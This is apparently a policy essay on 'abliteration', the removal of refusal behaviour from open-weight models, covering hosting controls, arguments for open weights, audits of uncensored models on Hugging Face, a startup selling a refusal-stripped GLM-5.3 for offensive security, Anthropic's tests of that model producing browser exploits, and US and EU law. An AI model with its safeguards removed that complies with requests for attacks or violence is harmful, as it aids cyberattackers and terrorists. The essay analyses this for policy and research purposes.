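The strongest controls are outside the weights. Brugere and colleagues list four that a company can add when it hosts a model: input filters, rate limits, monitoring, and revocable access. The developer of a closed model can also update it for everyone at once and see who is using it and for what. Hadley points out that if a government thinks a closed model is a security risk, the developer can withdraw access. Developers can't do this with an open-weight model.

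Any company that hosts a model can filter and monitor its own customers' use of it, whether or not it developed the model. If a developer publishes its weights and also offers a hosted service, users who dislike that service's rules can run the model elsewhere.

A licence gives the developer power through the courts. It can deter an identifiable company with something to lose, but it does little against an anonymous person with a copy of the weights. The developer can also sign the official file cryptographically. Other holders can change the weights but can't forge the signature, so people who want the original can check that they have it.

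### The case for publishing weights

Many people want open weights because the developer loses control. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) notes that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model stored on the user's own machine. For the same reason, nobody can restore its safeguards from outside. Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism and worries a good deal about altered models, says the argument is not against publishing weights. Organisations choose open models for privacy, cost and legal compliance, and states that will never build a leading laboratory can run them under their own law.

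Research also depends on open-weight models. Without access to activations, Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal direction, and outsiders could not have tested the defences against its removal. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers behind the test suite TamperBench, calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" in the University of Waterloo article *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The article also reports that defences do not yet seem strong enough to guarantee that a published model will stay safe.

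Some people have a legitimate reason to alter a model that refuses too much, as EdgeRunner AI did for its military users. In July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to deal with an attacker after a commercial model refused, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). This is a good argument for open models but a weaker one for removing all refusals, since GLM 5.2 apparently helped as published.

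WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, includes other uses, such as simulating terrorist attacks for law enforcement. It also quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that automatically removes refusals. Weidmann compares AI to a search engine and objects that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. Weidmann argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

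That argument is strongest for political speech, unpopular opinions and other subjects where reasonable people disagree about what a model should say, and much weaker for help with violence. WYSU reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, worries less about the information altered models provide than about their cheerfully encouraging an isolated person's plans.

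### How many altered models there are

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), the audit that Muhamed and colleagues cite, gives the fullest count. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", and found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. People had downloaded these models 43.1 million times, not counting 837 repositories with no download figures.

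The search terms behind these numbers included "roleplay", and they caught fine-tuned and merged models as well as direct edits. More than half of the models used a file format suited to home computers, and one account held 18.5% of the repositories, so many entries may be repackaged copies. One person who runs a model on several machines can also account for several downloads. For comparison, one popular model from Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads at the time. Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models in all, so altered models were about 0.4% of the total.

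Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Size made little difference, and some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion. Sokhansanj counted partial compliance as compliance and did not grade answers on whether they would work, so the test measures how often models comply more than how dangerous their answers are.

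Hadley found a similar gap with questions about terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. Two models with their safety training deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. But the models overall fully refused only 57% of requests, and compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Someone willing to lie could therefore get a lot of help from unaltered models.

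The number of direct edits seems to be growing quickly. According to WYSU, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models labelled as abliterated by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. They outnumbered models that had lost their safeguards in other ways.

In Sokhansanj's data, the five most popular accounts served 60.6% of all tracked downloads and the top 20 served 85.8%. A hosting site could therefore reduce casual use by acting against a few accounts. Determined users would still have their copies, and Weidmann is already working to keep the editing tool available if sites start removing altered models.

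### Selling a model without refusals

Most of these models are free downloads, but a company can also alter a model and sell access to it. On 31 August 2026, Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released that month by the Chinese company Z.ai. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the startup removed the mechanism behind refusals and advertised the result for offensive security work that other models decline. The startup says it changed nothing else and that the model's reasoning and coding are unaffected. Other researchers have measured side effects, so customers have reason to want tests before believing this.

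Abliteration keeps its altered weights private, runs the model itself and sells access, as Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) explains. The startup can therefore filter requests and cut off customers, which Z.ai cannot do for copies outside its own service. It blocks sexual content involving children and content about self-harm. But it does not store prompts or answers for regular access or require a standard identity check, so it may have little information to give investigators if someone misuses the model. Z.ai's licence allows commercial reuse, so Z.ai has no obvious legal objection to the sale.

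One investor, who hosts an AI podcast, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in altered copies of other companies' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found it alarming that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Hadley describes a similar danger, a hosted service that gives anyone with an account a frontier model without refusals. Very large models are hard to run at home, but users of a hosted service don't have to run the model themselves.

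In its defence, the startup argues that its customers should set the rules. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, uses the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." and offers software that can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request according to the customer's policy. According to Fame Systems, the startup also argues that identity checks are a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse, and that barriers to access could shut out smaller providers. The policy software is a safeguard for a bank that wants to control its own staff, but it doesn't protect the public from a customer who chooses not to use it.

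Concern about GLM-5.3 grew in late September, when Anthropic published tests of the model. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200. Anthropic combined abliteration with other techniques, so this did not test a direct edit alone. Wright (2026) writes in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* that the altered model failed all of Anthropic's tests of whether it would refuse ethically dubious requests, and that Anthropic expects governments and others to use such models to cause real harm. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, so independent tests would be useful, though the low cost is consistent with what academic researchers have found.

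On 23 October Abliteration released a cheaper service, this time based on a model from DeepSeek. At the time, website operators around the world were hurrying to fix two serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The startup said the service was for people defending their own products, but attackers could use it for the same work.

### What the law asks of people who modify models

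US federal policy deals mainly with developers and crimes, and contains little about modifying models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The order also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Someone who uses an altered model to attack a computer is therefore a clear target for prosecution, but someone who only alters or sells the model may not be.

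The voluntary review does not cover open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes a narrower exemption that applies only to open-weight models made by US companies. The exact terms are hard to check because the government had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Even if the review included open models, it would miss holders' edits, because it examines the developer's version before release and holders edit the weights afterwards.

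The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a person who modifies such a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A direct edit falls absurdly far below that line. Suppose a developer trained an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations for each weight and token, and running the model takes 2. A holder who calculates a direction from 400 prompts of 50 tokens each processes 20,000 tokens, so

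$$\frac{1}{3} \times 6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 2.4 \times 10^{23}, \qquad 2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 20{,}000 = 3.2 \times 10^{14}$$

The edit uses about 750 million times less computing than the threshold. Even a search through 1,000 edited versions, each tested on the same number of tokens, would use about 750,000 times less. Under this test, a person who removes nearly all of a model's refusals this way does not become its provider, although other laws may apply to what they do with it.

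The computing power used to alter a model is a reasonable sign of how much someone has added to its abilities, but a poor sign of how much they have changed its behaviour. A rule aimed at altered models would have to measure the change itself, for example by comparing how often the model refuses requests before and after. It would also need someone to enforce it against. Hadley proposes duties for hosting sites and for companies that run models for others, including checks on customers who use altered models at scale. Hadley also wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release and to publish the results. If the safeguards come off easily and the model is highly capable, Hadley thinks the developer should restrict or cancel the release, because release is the last decision about the weights that the developer makes alone.
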